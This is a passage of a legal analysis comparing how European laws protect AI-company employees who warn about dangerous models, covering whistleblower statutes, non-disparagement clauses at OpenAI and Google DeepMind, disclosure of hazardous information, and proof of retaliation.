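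The classification matters because French law treats a dismissal that violates a fundamental freedom as void, as CMS's *Licenciement pour divergence de vue* explains. The employee can ask for her job back, and the usual limits on compensation do not apply. The Laboratoire de droit social (2026), a research centre at Assas University in Paris, suspects these limits partly explain why employees now invoke fundamental freedoms so often.

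### The French definition of a whistleblower

France's main whistleblower statute is the Sapin II law of 2016, which parliament amended in 2022. It protects an individual who, in good faith and without direct financial reward, reports or discloses information about a crime, a breach of the law, or "a threat or harm to the general interest". The last category does not require a breach of the law, and the 2022 amendment removed the requirement that the threat or harm be serious.

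This definition suits AI concerns better than any other in the five countries. An evaluator who finds that a lawful model could help people build weapons can report a threat to the general interest without identifying a rule the company has broken. The definition also omits the British word "likely", so she can argue that even a small chance of mass deaths is a threat. Her employer may answer that a remote possibility is speculation, so she still needs evidence for her estimate. She must also report information, not merely an opinion that AI is moving too fast.

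France's good faith requirement is stricter than the Directive, under which motive is irrelevant. French judges can reduce the difference by treating good faith mainly as the whistleblower's belief in the information. The ban on direct financial reward would deny protection to someone who sold test results to a newspaper, but not to someone who merely hoped for a better job.

A French employee can report internally or go straight to an authority. If she does not know which authority handles her concern, she can ask the Defender of Rights, an independent public body, to direct her to the right one. She can go public if an authority fails to act in time, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the general interest, such as a risk of irreversible harm. Unlike the Directive's exception for urgent danger, the French one can cover a danger that involves no breach of the law.

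The French statute excludes information covered by defence secrecy, medical secrecy and lawyers' professional secrecy. The exception for urgent danger does not apply if publication would harm defence or national security, so an engineer on a military AI project may be limited to the official channels. But France also protects nonprofit organisations that help a whistleblower, while the Directive only requires protection for individuals who help. An AI safety charity in Paris can therefore advise an engineer with less fear of reprisals.

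### Ireland

Ireland's constitution guarantees the right to express opinions freely, subject to public order and morality, and a 2003 statute requires Irish courts to interpret the law in line with the Convention as far as possible. But employees seldom rely on the constitution against a private company. They usually claim unfair dismissal, which normally requires a year's service, and the tribunal asks whether the employer acted reasonably. In *Kiernan v. A Wear* (2008), a shop worker had insulted her manager on the social network Bebo. The tribunal thought she deserved strong criticism and perhaps discipline, but found dismissal disproportionate.

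In Ireland, a dismissal that results mainly from an employee's political opinions is automatically unfair, which may help someone who campaigns for a halt to AI development. But Irish equality law covers religious belief and has no separate protection for philosophical belief. An engineer whose pacifism is purely secular therefore has a weaker position there than in Britain.

Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014, amended in 2022 to implement the Directive, resembles the British whistleblowing rules. A worker must reasonably believe that her information tends to show a "relevant wrongdoing" that she learned of in a work-related context. Most of the listed wrongdoings are also on the British list, including crimes, breaches of legal obligations and danger to anyone's health or safety. The Irish list adds misuse of public money, gross mismanagement by a public body, and breaches of EU law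 in the areas the Directive covers, but it leaves out breaches of the worker's own contract.

The Irish Act covers reports of danger to health or safety even when no law has been broken, so it can cover concerns about a lawful AI release. As in Britain, the danger must already exist or be "likely", and Irish courts could read that word strictly or generously. Unlike British law, the Irish Act has no separate public interest test. The worker's motive is irrelevant.

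The Irish Supreme Court interpreted the health and safety category broadly in *Baranya v. Rosderra Irish Meats* (2021). Robert Baranya, a meat plant worker, had told his employer that his task was causing him pain. The Labour Court treated this as a personal grievance, but the Supreme Court held that a complaint about a worker's own safety can be a protected disclosure, and sent the case back. Parliament then excluded grievances that concern only the worker who makes them. A warning about an AI model that could injure the public is well outside that exclusion.

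Workers can report to their employer, to a listed regulator or to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who passes reports to a suitable body. The Commissioner's role helps with AI concerns because workers do not have to guess which regulator is responsible. Workers can go public if they reasonably believe that their information is substantially true and that the wrongdoing may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Because "wrongdoing" can include lawful dangers to safety, this exception is also wider than the Directive's.

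### A safety evaluator in Dublin

The Irish Act has an exclusion that could affect many people who work on AI safety. A matter is not a wrongdoing if it is the function of the worker or her employer to "detect, investigate or prosecute" it and it does not involve an act or omission by the employer. Without this rule, a police officer could turn every routine case file into a protected disclosure. But a safety evaluator is also paid to detect dangers, and a danger that falls within her function can count as a wrongdoing only if it involves an act or omission by her employer.

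Suppose she works for an AI company, finds that a new model gives usable help with making a toxin, and reports this to managers, who release the model anyway. The exclusion does not apply, because releasing the model is the employer's own act. The result should be the same if the model is already on sale and the managers ignore her report, since ignoring it is an omission by the employer.

Her position is less clear if she has just finished the tests and nobody has decided anything. The company could argue that the test report is an ordinary product of her job. She can answer that the company built the model and plans to sell it, so the danger already involves its acts. This answer seems right, but it would be stronger if her report described what the company has done or failed to do, such as refusing to fund a further test.

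Now suppose her job is to look for misuse, and she finds a customer using the model to commit fraud. She sends the evidence to a newspaper, and the company dismisses her. The exclusion probably applies, because detecting such fraud was her job and the customer was at fault. It would not apply if the company had read her findings and kept the customer for the revenue.

The exclusion could do the most harm to employees of independent testing firms. For example, a tester might discover a serious danger in a model that an AI company hired her firm to examine, and the AI company might ignore it. Her employer has done nothing wrong, and its job is to find such dangers. Read literally, the exclusion leaves her unprotected if she goes to a regulator and the testing firm dismisses her to avoid losing a client. She would be protected if the firm had suppressed or softened her findings, because the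 matter would then involve the firm's own conduct.

She has two arguments against a literal reading. First, the words "investigate or prosecute" suggest that legislators had official duties in mind, not commercial testing contracts. Second, the Directive contains no such exclusion, so if her report concerns a breach of the AI Act, Irish judges should interpret the exclusion as narrowly as its wording allows. The second argument does not help if she reports a danger that breaks no law, because the Directive does not cover such reports.

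### The Netherlands

Dutch judges can apply Article 10 of the Convention directly, and they combine it with a Civil Code article that requires employers and employees to treat each other properly. In *Quirijns v. TGB* (2012), the Dutch Supreme Court accepted that the Civil Code article obliges employees to be discreet and loyal, so they should normally raise suspected wrongdoing internally first. Crude insults receive little protection, and in the same year a court in Arnhem ended the contract of a worker at the shop chain Blokker who had insulted the company on Facebook after it refused him an advance on his wages.

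Dutch procedure helps employees who speak out. An employer that wants to dismiss someone for her conduct must first ask a court to end the contract, unless she agrees to leave, the case is urgent, or one of a few other exceptions applies. A researcher who has criticised her company can therefore usually put her arguments about free expression to a judge while she is still employed. In most other countries, she would have to bring a claim after being dismissed.

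The Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 protects people who report a suspected *misstand*, or abuse. The word covers a breach of EU law, or a risk of one. It also covers an act or omission that affects the public interest and involves one of the following:

- a breach, or a risk of a breach, of a statutory rule
- a breach, or a risk of a breach, of an employer's internal rule, if the rule imposes a concrete obligation and the employer adopted it on the basis of a statutory rule
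- a danger to public health, to people's safety, to the environment, or to the proper functioning of a public service or a company, as a result of improper conduct

A matter affects the public interest at least when it goes beyond personal interests and is serious, extensive or part of a pattern. A single release of a dangerous model could be serious enough, but a dispute about one engineer's bonus would not be.

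The third category can cover a lawful AI release, but the company may argue that releasing a product is not "improper conduct" if no law forbids it. The employee can answer that conduct can be improper without being unlawful, since the first category already covers breaches of the law. She might show that managers ignored their own experts, hid test results or abandoned a public promise. She could also argue that "improper conduct" qualifies only the last danger listed, the danger to the functioning of a service or company. The previous Dutch statute listed the dangers separately and attached the condition only to that one. She would be unwise to depend on this argument if she has evidence of improper conduct.

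The rule on internal policies is unusual and could be important for AI. A voluntary safety policy does not qualify, because no statute requires it. But if a company wrote its safety framework to meet its duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, an employee could argue that breaching a concrete promise in that framework is an abuse, without having to prove that the company also breached Article 55.

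The Netherlands also has a public Whistleblowers Authority (*Huis voor Klokkenluiders*), which opened in 2016. One department gives free and confidential advice to people who are considering a report. A separate department investigates abuses and how employers have treated the people who reported them. An engineer who cannot tell whether her concern is a *misstand* can therefore ask for advice before she reports it. The Authority publishes findings and recommendations but cannot order a company to reinstate a dismissed employee, who may still need to go to court. Employees can also report directly to certain regulators, including those for data protection, competition and health care.

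### Switzerland

Switzerland has no general whistleblower statute. Its government tried for years to write the courts' rules on whistleblowing into the Code of Obligations, which governs private employment, but the lower house of parliament finally rejected the bill in March 2020. Critics on the left thought the bill protected employees too little, and others found it too complicated. Federal civil servants have a statutory right to report irregularities, but it does not cover private-sector employees such as an engineer at Google in Zurich.

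Swiss private-sector employees rely on a few articles of the Code of Obligations. Article 321a requires them to protect the employer's legitimate interests and keep its secrets. Article 336 makes it abusive to dismiss an employee for exercising a constitutional right, such as freedom of expression, unless doing so breached a duty under her contract or seriously disrupted cooperation in the business. A Zurich researcher dismissed for posting a civil opinion about AI risk can therefore argue that the dismissal was abusive, and her employer can answer that the post was disloyal or that her team can no longer work with her.

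Even if she wins, the dismissal stands and she receives only limited compensation. Swiss employers can also generally end a contract without a good reason if they give notice, so this article protects her less than it may appear to.

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court judges an employee's disclosure by whether it was proportionate. In a leading 2001 judgment, it held that the employee should first tell the employer, then the competent authority if the employer does not respond, and the public only if the authority does nothing. This order resembles the one the European Court of Human Rights prefers, but Swiss judges have sometimes applied it severely.

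Esther Wyler and Margrit Zopfi worked in Zurich's social services department and gave a magazine documents about welfare fraud that they thought their superiors were tolerating. A trial court acquitted them of breaching official secrecy, but an appeal court convicted them. The Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2011 because they could have turned to other official bodies first. This was a criminal case against public employees, but the same reasoning would make it hard for an AI engineer to justify going straight to a journalist.

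The Swiss order of disclosure also works badly when a danger is lawful. An engineer who has told her managers may find that no authority has the power to act, particularly as Switzerland has no equivalent of the AI Act. She can argue that reporting to an authority is therefore pointless and that she may go public. Since *Halet*, she can also argue that the Convention does not always require an internal report when she objects to an employer's normal, lawful business. Swiss courts have to take account of that judgment, but they have not settled how it changes the order for private employees.

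Reporting to the EU could be even riskier. Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes people who reveal Swiss business secrets to foreign authorities or companies. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the European Commission about practices that broke European competition rules. The Commission fined the company, but documents the Commission had handed over helped Roche identify Adams. The Swiss police arrested him, and a court gave him a suspended prison sentence. In 1985 the EU's Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay for half the damage he had suffered.

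An engineer in Zurich who wants to use the EU AI Office's reporting tool to report a model that her company sells in Europe should get Swiss legal advice before she attaches any internal documents, because she could be prosecuted for disclosing them. A court today would have to weigh the public interest under Article 10 of the Convention, which might lead to a different result from the one in Adams's case.

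### One dangerous release under five laws

Suppose an evaluator works for a company with 100 employees that sells a specialised biology model. Her tests show that the model could help someone with basic laboratory training make a dangerous toxin. She has checked the results and told her managers, who release the model anyway. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not apply to such a specialised one, and no other law forbids the release. Nobody has been hurt yet. The table compares what happens if she posts a politely worded opinion that the release is reckless with what happens if she sends the test results to a competent authority.

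| Country | Her public opinion | Does a whistleblower statute cover her report? | Main difficulty with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Article 5 of the Basic Law protects it, even if it is sharply worded. | Probably not. | She must show that a crime is very likely, or rely on the Strasbourg criteria. |
| France | Judges weigh it against the company's interests, and a dismissal that violates her freedom is void. | Yes, as a threat to the general interest. | She must show that the threat is more than speculation. |
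| Ireland | She can claim unfair dismissal, usually after a year's service. | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the release endangers people or is likely to. | A court may read "likely" strictly. |
| Netherlands | Judges apply Article 10 of the Convention, usually before she loses her job. | Probably, as a danger to public health or safety. | The company may say that a lawful release is not improper conduct. |
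| Switzerland | A dismissal is abusive unless she was disloyal or seriously disrupted the business. | No general statute exists. | Judges decide whether the report was proportionate, and an abusive dismissal still ends her contract. |

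## Confidentiality, trade secrets and non-disparagement clauses

An evaluator with a statutory right to report a dangerous model may also have signed a contract that forbids her to reveal test results, or to criticise the company at all. European law overrides such a contract when her disclosure qualifies for protection. It gives much less protection to a former employee who calls the company reckless without revealing any information. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both used contracts that forbid such criticism.

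### Three ways to restrict speech

Confidentiality terms forbid employees from revealing information that the company keeps secret. English law imposes such a duty even when the contract does not mention it, but after the employee leaves, the unwritten duty covers only trade secrets and similarly sensitive material. Companies therefore usually write a broader duty into the contract.

Non-disparagement clauses forbid criticism even when it reveals no secret, so an engineer can breach one by repeating criticism that a newspaper has already printed. Truth is generally a defense to a defamation claim, but a typical non-disparagement clause makes no exception for true statements.

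A company can also use an employee's shares as leverage. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar rights that "vest", meaning the employee earns them over several years. The company may threaten to cancel vested shares, or to exclude their owner from the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can turn shares into cash. A company must sue to enforce a clause, and the judge will hear about the employee's freedom of expression, but it can withhold shares and wait for the employee to sue.

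### When the law overrides a contract

Under Article 21(2) of the EU Whistleblower Directive, people who report or publish information in line with the Directive have not breached "any restriction on disclosure of information" and are not liable for the disclosure, if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal a breach. The preamble lists loyalty clauses and non-disclosure agreements among these restrictions, but excludes superfluous information from the protection. An engineer who reports that her company skipped a required evaluation can attach the testing schedule, but not a customer list from the same folder.

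Under Article 21(3), she is also not liable for how she obtained the documents, unless she committed a "self-standing criminal offence". According to the preamble, she may copy files she has lawful access to and take them off the premises, even if her contract forbids it. She may also look at a colleague's emails or at files she does not normally use. Trespass and hacking remain crimes. This distinction is awkward for software engineers because many countries criminalise unauthorised access to a computer. Opening a shared folder unrelated to her job is probably safe, but using a colleague's password is not. Even if she commits a crime to get the documents, she remains protected for disclosing them.

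A company may sue a whistleblower instead of firing her. Article 21(7) covers claims for defamation, breach of copyright, breach of secrecy, breach of data protection rules and disclosure of trade secrets. She can ask the court to dismiss the claim because she made a protected report, and under the preamble the company must prove that she did not meet the conditions for protection. Under Article 24, no "agreement, policy, form or condition of employment" can waive or limit these rights, including an advance agreement to settle disputes by private arbitration. An engineer who accepts a severance payment, however large, therefore keeps her right to make a protected report about a breach of the AI Act.

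The EU has a separate law on trade secrets, *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It protects information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that the company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights plainly qualify. It is less clear whether a report showing that a model is dangerous does, since keeping it secret may only spare the company embarrassment. But the company can argue that rivals would learn from its test methods, or that publication would damage its business, which the preamble treats as a sign of commercial value. The directive does not let companies stop departing employees from using skills they honestly acquired in their job, so a researcher can take her general knowledge of safety testing to a charity or a competitor.

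A newspaper can be liable as well as its source. According to EUR-Lex's summary, using or disclosing a trade secret is also unlawful for someone who should have known that it came from a person who was disclosing it unlawfully. Article 5, in the chapter *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets*, requires judges to dismiss claims against both of them in certain cases, including when they disclosed the secret:

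- to exercise the right to freedom of expression and information
- to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", if they acted to protect the general public interest
- as workers, to their representatives, so that the representatives could do their job

The Trade Secrets Directive's exception for misconduct is wider than the Whistleblower Directive in that it can cover conduct that breaks no law, but narrower in that the person's purpose matters. The European Parliament's summary of the law suggests that a well-founded belief held in good faith is enough. BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016), a statement by two German employers' federations, called the protection for informants unduly strong. The federations have a point about certainty, because the Trade Secrets Directive does not define misconduct and a company cannot know which lawful practices a judge will include, though the same vagueness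 is useful to AI staff.

The exception for free expression applies even if the employee's disclosure reveals no misconduct. Because the judge is applying EU law, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also applies, though it usually does not when an employee challenges an ordinary dismissal. However, Article 5 blocks only claims under trade secrets law and does not prevent the company from dismissing the employee or suing her for breaching a non-disparagement clause.

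In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids terms that would prevent a protected disclosure in any agreement between a worker and employer, including one that settles a legal dispute. It also covers former workers. In other cases, English judges can still refuse to enforce confidentiality if the public interest in disclosure outweighs it. In *Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1984), two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal lifted an injunction against publication because drivers might have been wrongly convicted, even though the company had done nothing wrong. An evaluator who leaks alarming test results for a lawful AI model could make much the same argument.

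All these rules help people who reveal information. A former employee who writes that her old company "cares more about winning than about safety" has not reported a breach, made a protected disclosure or revealed a trade secret. If she signed a non-disparagement clause, she must rely on general contract law and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

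Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign its exit agreement, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. By his account, that was about 85% of his family's wealth.

In May 2024, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, reported that she had seen OpenAI's agreement for departing employees. It banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Some employees had only seven days to decide.

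The forum post *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees* explains that employees joined under a contract that said they would lose their vested units if they did not sign a "general release" on leaving. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job. Employees discovered only when they left that OpenAI's release also contained a lifelong ban on criticism. The post argues that they had never agreed to this ban, and that the company could not add a new term without offering something new in return.

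That argument is strongest for someone who refused to sign, as Kokotajlo did, because the original contract did not say that he would have to give up criticism to keep his equity. It is weaker for someone who read the release, took advice and signed. But few people would have paid a lawyer to test the argument when they could lose most of their savings.

On 18 May 2024, a day after Piper's first article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature on them. By 23 May, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and had released them from the ban on criticism, unless the company had also promised not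 to criticize them. It also removed the ban from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity, and two weeks later he signed the open letter on the right to warn.

American law governed these agreements and sets its own limits on them. In Britain, OpenAI would have faced further obstacles. An employee can normally sign away a claim for unfair dismissal only after taking independent advice, and Acas, the public conciliation service, recommends allowing at least ten days to consider a settlement. English courts also will not enforce a penalty for breach of contract that is out of all proportion to the company's legitimate interests. That rule could protect someone who signed and later criticised the company. It would probably not have helped Kokotajlo, because he risked losing his equity for refusing to sign, which did not breach a promise to stay silent.

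### The clause in Google DeepMind's British contracts

Two departures in October 2026 drew attention to a similar ban at Google DeepMind. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, resigned early in the month over Google's military work. Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer who had worked at the company's London office for three years, left on 20 October and published her resignation letter, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). She wrote in the letter that she spoke only for herself.

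Liguori and Kirsch both objected to an agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that Liguori gave the BBC an interview despite the restrictions in her contract. She said she was ashamed to work at Google and that colleagues were afraid of retaliation. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. He also wrote on X that staff were scared to speak because their contracts forbade public criticism (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). Google replied that it had dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

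Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found the same ban, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. The Post saw a contract under which the ban continued after the employee left. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) explains that the contract set no end date for the ban, so in practice it lasted for life. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many staff had accepted the ban as a condition of getting the job.

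Dozens of employees discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. Some criticised it openly, and others posted an emoji of the number 1984, a reference to George Orwell's novel. On 30 October, a Google executive joined the discussion and said that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. A spokesperson later said that Google had recently removed "the post-termination aspect" of such clauses from its terms for new hires. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) notes that existing contracts have not changed.

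Google's concessions leave its British staff in different positions:

- New hires may criticise Google once they leave, but the change seems to leave the ban in place while they work there.
- People who have already left under the old contracts have Google's promise, but the clause is still in their contracts.
- Current staff with old contracts have the same promise for the day they leave, and the ban applies to them until then.

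Staff want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts as well. Spider's Web points out that a promise not to use a term is not the same as removing it. English law can hold a company to a clear promise if someone has relied on it and it would be unfair to go back on it. An engineer who relied on Google's statement and criticised the company would therefore have a good defence. But a company can usually withdraw such a promise for the future by giving reasonable notice, and new management might do so. If Google does not intend to enforce the clause, it would lose very little by deleting it.

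Section 43J would have given Liguori and Kirsch little certainty. Her expression of shame about her employer is an opinion. His remark about the Pentagon contract contains facts, but he would have needed a reasonable belief that they tended to show a crime, a danger or another listed failure, and he would have had to meet the strict conditions for going to the media. One employee told The Washington Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate people. Whatever Google intended, a clause can have that effect, because staff who do not know whether it binds them will often keep quiet.

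### Would a court enforce a lifelong ban on criticism?

The European Court of Human Rights does not seem to have decided a case about such a ban, so the answer has to come from related cases. A company defending one would begin with *Rommelfanger v. Germany* (1989), decided by the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened applications to the Court. A Catholic hospital had dismissed a doctor for signing a public letter about abortion. The Commission rejected his complaint and said that the Convention permits people to limit their freedom of expression by contract, if they do so freely. In *Mionis v. Democratic Press* (2017), the English Court of Appeal held a Greek newspaper publisher to a promise it had made to settle a libel claim, which was not to write about a financier in connection with certain subjects.

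AI companies can add that their researchers are well paid, have a choice of employers and can understand the contracts they sign. Public arguments can also be unfair, because if a former employee says a company ignored a danger, the company may be unable to answer without revealing its own secrets. Spider's Web notes that an employee may also misjudge a risk, lack the business context or simply dislike a lawful decision.

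These arguments justify some restrictions, but they are a poor basis for one that lasts for life and covers every subject. The publisher in *Mionis* had lawyers and gave up a defined set of topics to settle a lawsuit. A DeepMind recruit signed standard terms to get a job, and staff went back to check their contracts in 2026, which suggests that many had not noticed the clause. Such consent is a weak reason to silence someone decades later. If an insider gets something wrong, the company can reply, and it can sue for defamation if she makes false accusations that do serious damage.

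Two other judgments favour employees. In *Matúz v. Hungary* (2014), the state broadcaster had dismissed a journalist who breached a confidentiality clause by publishing a book that used internal documents to accuse it of censorship. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10, partly because the Hungarian courts had focused on the breach of contract and neglected the book's subject. In October 2024, Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a standard term is void if it requires employees to stay silent indefinitely about all of a company's internal affairs. A lifelong ban on criticism is at least as broad, since it also covers public knowledge.

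A court bound by Article 10 would probably refuse to stop a former employee from criticising a company's approach to AI safety. In England, the Human Rights Act makes it particularly hard to get an injunction before trial, because the company must show that it is likely to win. A claim for damages would also be difficult, because the company would have to prove what the criticism had cost it. The company would have a much better chance if the clause lasted a year or two, the employee had negotiated it with a lawyer's help in return for a real payment, and she breached it with a personal attack on a former manager.

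The effect of a non-disparagement clause is less clear for current employees. They already owe the company loyalty, so the clause adds less to their obligations. A judge would have to weigh the nature of the employee's words, the motive, the harm and the penalty, as in *Herbai v. Hungary*. The clause may be evidence that the employee knew the company objected to public criticism, but it cannot establish that dismissal was proportionate.

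### Model weights, security flaws and dangerous instructions

Employers have a much stronger case for secrecy when the information itself is dangerous, like the details of an unrepaired security flaw. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the company's supervision and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Prompts that make a model explain how to produce a toxin are a risk to people with no connection to the company. An employee who honestly believes that publishing such material serves the public may be badly wrong.

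When the information itself could be dangerous, legal protection depends mainly on how much the employee needed to disclose. Article 21(2) of the EU Whistleblower Directive protects only what she reasonably thought necessary to reveal the breach. An employee who can report how often prompts for making a toxin worked will rarely need to disclose the prompts themselves. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, judges must weigh harm to third parties as well as to the employer. In Britain, a worker who goes to the press is protected only if she acted reasonably, and she loses her whistleblowing protection if the disclosure is itself a crime, as publishing instructions useful to terrorists may be.

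Employees can disclose more to an authority than to the public. Article 16(4) of the Whistleblower Directive requires states to ensure that authorities use trade secrets from a report only as needed for proper follow-up. An investigator may need the full test records to check a claim that the public can understand from a brief summary.

Computer security researchers have long practice in separating a warning from the dangerous detail. Google's own team for finding flaws in software, Project Zero, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing how it works. In July 2025, the team also began a trial in which it announces within about a week that it has found a flaw and which product is affected, but withholds the technical details. An AI employee can divide her material in a similar way:

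| Subject of the warning | What she can tell the public | What she should keep for an authority or for people who can fix the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Poor security for model weights | That the company has ignored warnings about theft | Which controls are weak and who can get past them. Nobody needs a copy of the weights. |
| An unrepaired security flaw | That a serious flaw exists and how long the company has known | How to exploit it |
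| A model that helps with weapons or cyberattacks | How often it gave working help, and how the testers measured this | The prompts and the model's answers |

Even a careful warning carries some risk, because it tells attackers where to look. Project Zero accepts that risk so that users and other companies know a repair is needed. An employee has a similar justification if the company has had time to fix the flaw and has not done so. Her justification is weak if she learned of the flaw yesterday and the engineers are already fixing it.

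Companies can also misuse the argument by labelling a whole report hazardous when only one appendix is. A judge should ask which passages would help someone do harm. If the employee removed those passages before publishing the report, the danger of the technology is no longer a good reason to punish her, and the company can rely only on its ordinary commercial interest in secrecy.

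## Proving retaliation and obtaining a remedy

An employee whose report is legally protected can still lose her case if the court does not link the report to what her employer did to her. Employers rarely say in a dismissal letter that they are dismissing someone for speaking out. They cite misconduct, poor performance, redundancy or the mishandling of information, as OpenAI did when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Sometimes the stated reason is true. EU and British law differ on who must prove the employer's reason and on how strong the link with the report must be.

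### The presumption in EU law

Under Article 21(5) of the Whistleblower Directive, the employee must establish that she made a report or public disclosure and suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". The preamble justifies this rule on the basis that employers tend to present retaliation as something else and have more power and resources to document their version.

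The law is less clear when an employer had mixed motives. According to the preamble, the employer must show that its action was "not linked in any way" to the report. A company that had real grounds for dismissing an engineer, but acted on them partly because her report had annoyed a director, would fail that test. It might still satisfy the binding text of Article 21(5). The stricter reading fits the Directive's purpose better, because an employer can find fault with almost anyone's work if it looks hard enough.

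The Directive's presumption does not help a researcher who loses her job for an opinion. In Germany, it generally does not help someone who reports a lawful danger either. A Swiss employee has to prove her employer's motive, although judges accept strong circumstantial evidence. The European Court of Human Rights applies a rule similar to the Directive's presumption in claims against the state. In *Baka v. Hungary* (2016), a judge lost his post as president of the Supreme Court after criticising judicial reforms. The European Court held that once there is initial evidence of a link between the speech and the sanction, the government has to disprove that link.

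### Two British tests

British law sets a lower standard for proving that a report caused a demotion than for proving that it caused a dismissal. A worker who complains of harm short of dismissal wins if her disclosure had more than a trivial influence on how her employer treated her. An employee who complains of dismissal must show that the disclosure was the only or principal reason. If a manager dismisses her mainly for missed deadlines and partly for her report, the whistleblowing claim fails. It also fails if the two reasons mattered equally, as an intervener told the Supreme Court in *Interveners Case Rice v Wicked Vision Ltd*.

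For eight years, employees could avoid the stricter test. In *Timis v. Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal let them sue the colleague who had decided to dismiss them, treat the dismissal as an ordinary "detriment" and hold the employer liable for it too. The Supreme Court ended this on 2 December 2026 in *Rice v. Wicked Vision*. Employees can still sue over what happened before the dismissal, such as a suspension or a flawed investigation, according to Lewis Silkin's *Supreme Court Restores Order In A Landmark Whistleblowing Decision* (2026). Workers who are not employees can still treat the loss of their work as a detriment. A freelance tester who loses a contract with an AI company after giving a warning therefore has a lower standard to meet than a staff tester dismissed after giving the same warning.

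The burden of proof in Britain depends partly on length of service. If an employee has worked long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, the employer must prove its reason for dismissing her. If she says the real reason was her disclosure, she must produce some evidence of that. A tribunal that disbelieves the employer may conclude that she is right, but it may also find a reason that neither side put forward. An employee with shorter service must prove that her disclosure was the reason.

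Someone whose case rests on a protected belief has less to prove. Under the Equality Act, she only has to prove facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, and the employer must then prove that it did not discriminate. The belief also does not have to be the main reason for the dismissal.

### Hidden reasons

Kam Jhuti was in her trial period at Royal Mail when she made protected disclosures. Her line manager bullied her and created a false record of poor performance. Royal Mail appointed another employee to decide whether to dismiss her. Jhuti was off work with stress, anxiety and depression and could not give her side of the story. The decision-maker believed the record and dismissed her for poor performance.

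The employment tribunal rejected Jhuti's claim of whistleblowing dismissal because the decision-maker had acted honestly. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that result in *Royal Mail Group Ltd (Respondent) v Jhuti (Appellant)* (2019). If someone above an employee hides their reason for wanting her dismissed behind an invented one, and the decision-maker adopts the invented reason, the law treats the hidden reason as the reason for the dismissal.

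The judges expected such cases to be uncommon, and their rule is fairly narrow because it applies only when a superior invents the reason for dismissal. An AI company's head of research might respond to a report by asking the security team to search for anything the employee has done wrong. If the team finds a genuine breach of policy and an honest manager dismisses her for it, the reason is not invented, and she may not be able to rely on *Jhuti*.

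### The disclosure and the way she made it

Ling Kong was head of financial audit at the London arm of Gulf International Bank. In October 2018 she told the head of legal, Jenny Harding, that the bank's deals with other companies used a contract template that was designed for lending between banks and lacked enough safeguards. Harding left the meeting upset and slammed the door. The next day, Kong wrote to Harding that she had no concern about her integrity, but that the legal team's questions reflected on its "legal awareness". Harding refused mediation and said she could no longer work with Kong. The bank dismissed Kong in December.

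According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the tribunal found that Kong's disclosure had materially influenced how Harding treated her, but that she had brought her claim over that treatment too late. The tribunal held that the bank had dismissed her mainly for questioning Harding's professional competence, which it treated as separate from the disclosure. Kong therefore lost her whistleblowing dismissal claim, although she won her claim for ordinary unfair dismissal.

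The Court of Appeal upheld this. An employer can object to how an employee raised a concern without objecting to the concern itself, and her conduct need not reach any particular level of seriousness. But tribunals must examine such explanations closely. The more ordinary her conduct was, the harder it is to believe that the employer dismissed her for it.

The whistleblowing charity Protect, which intervened in the case, objected in *Court of Appeal passes down judgment on Kong vs Gulf International Bank* (2022) that employers can now dismiss people for how they raise a concern, even if they do so reasonably. Its barrister argued that whistleblowers need protection because disclosures always upset people. As Littleton Chambers' *Kong in the Court of Appeal* points out, he did not ask the court to abandon the distinction between a disclosure and the manner in which it is made.

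In *Bolton School v. Evans* (2006), a teacher had broken into his school's computer network to prove that it was insecure. The Court of Appeal held that the school had disciplined him for the break-in, not for telling the headmaster. An engineer who attacks her company's servers to show that someone could steal a model's weights would face the same argument.

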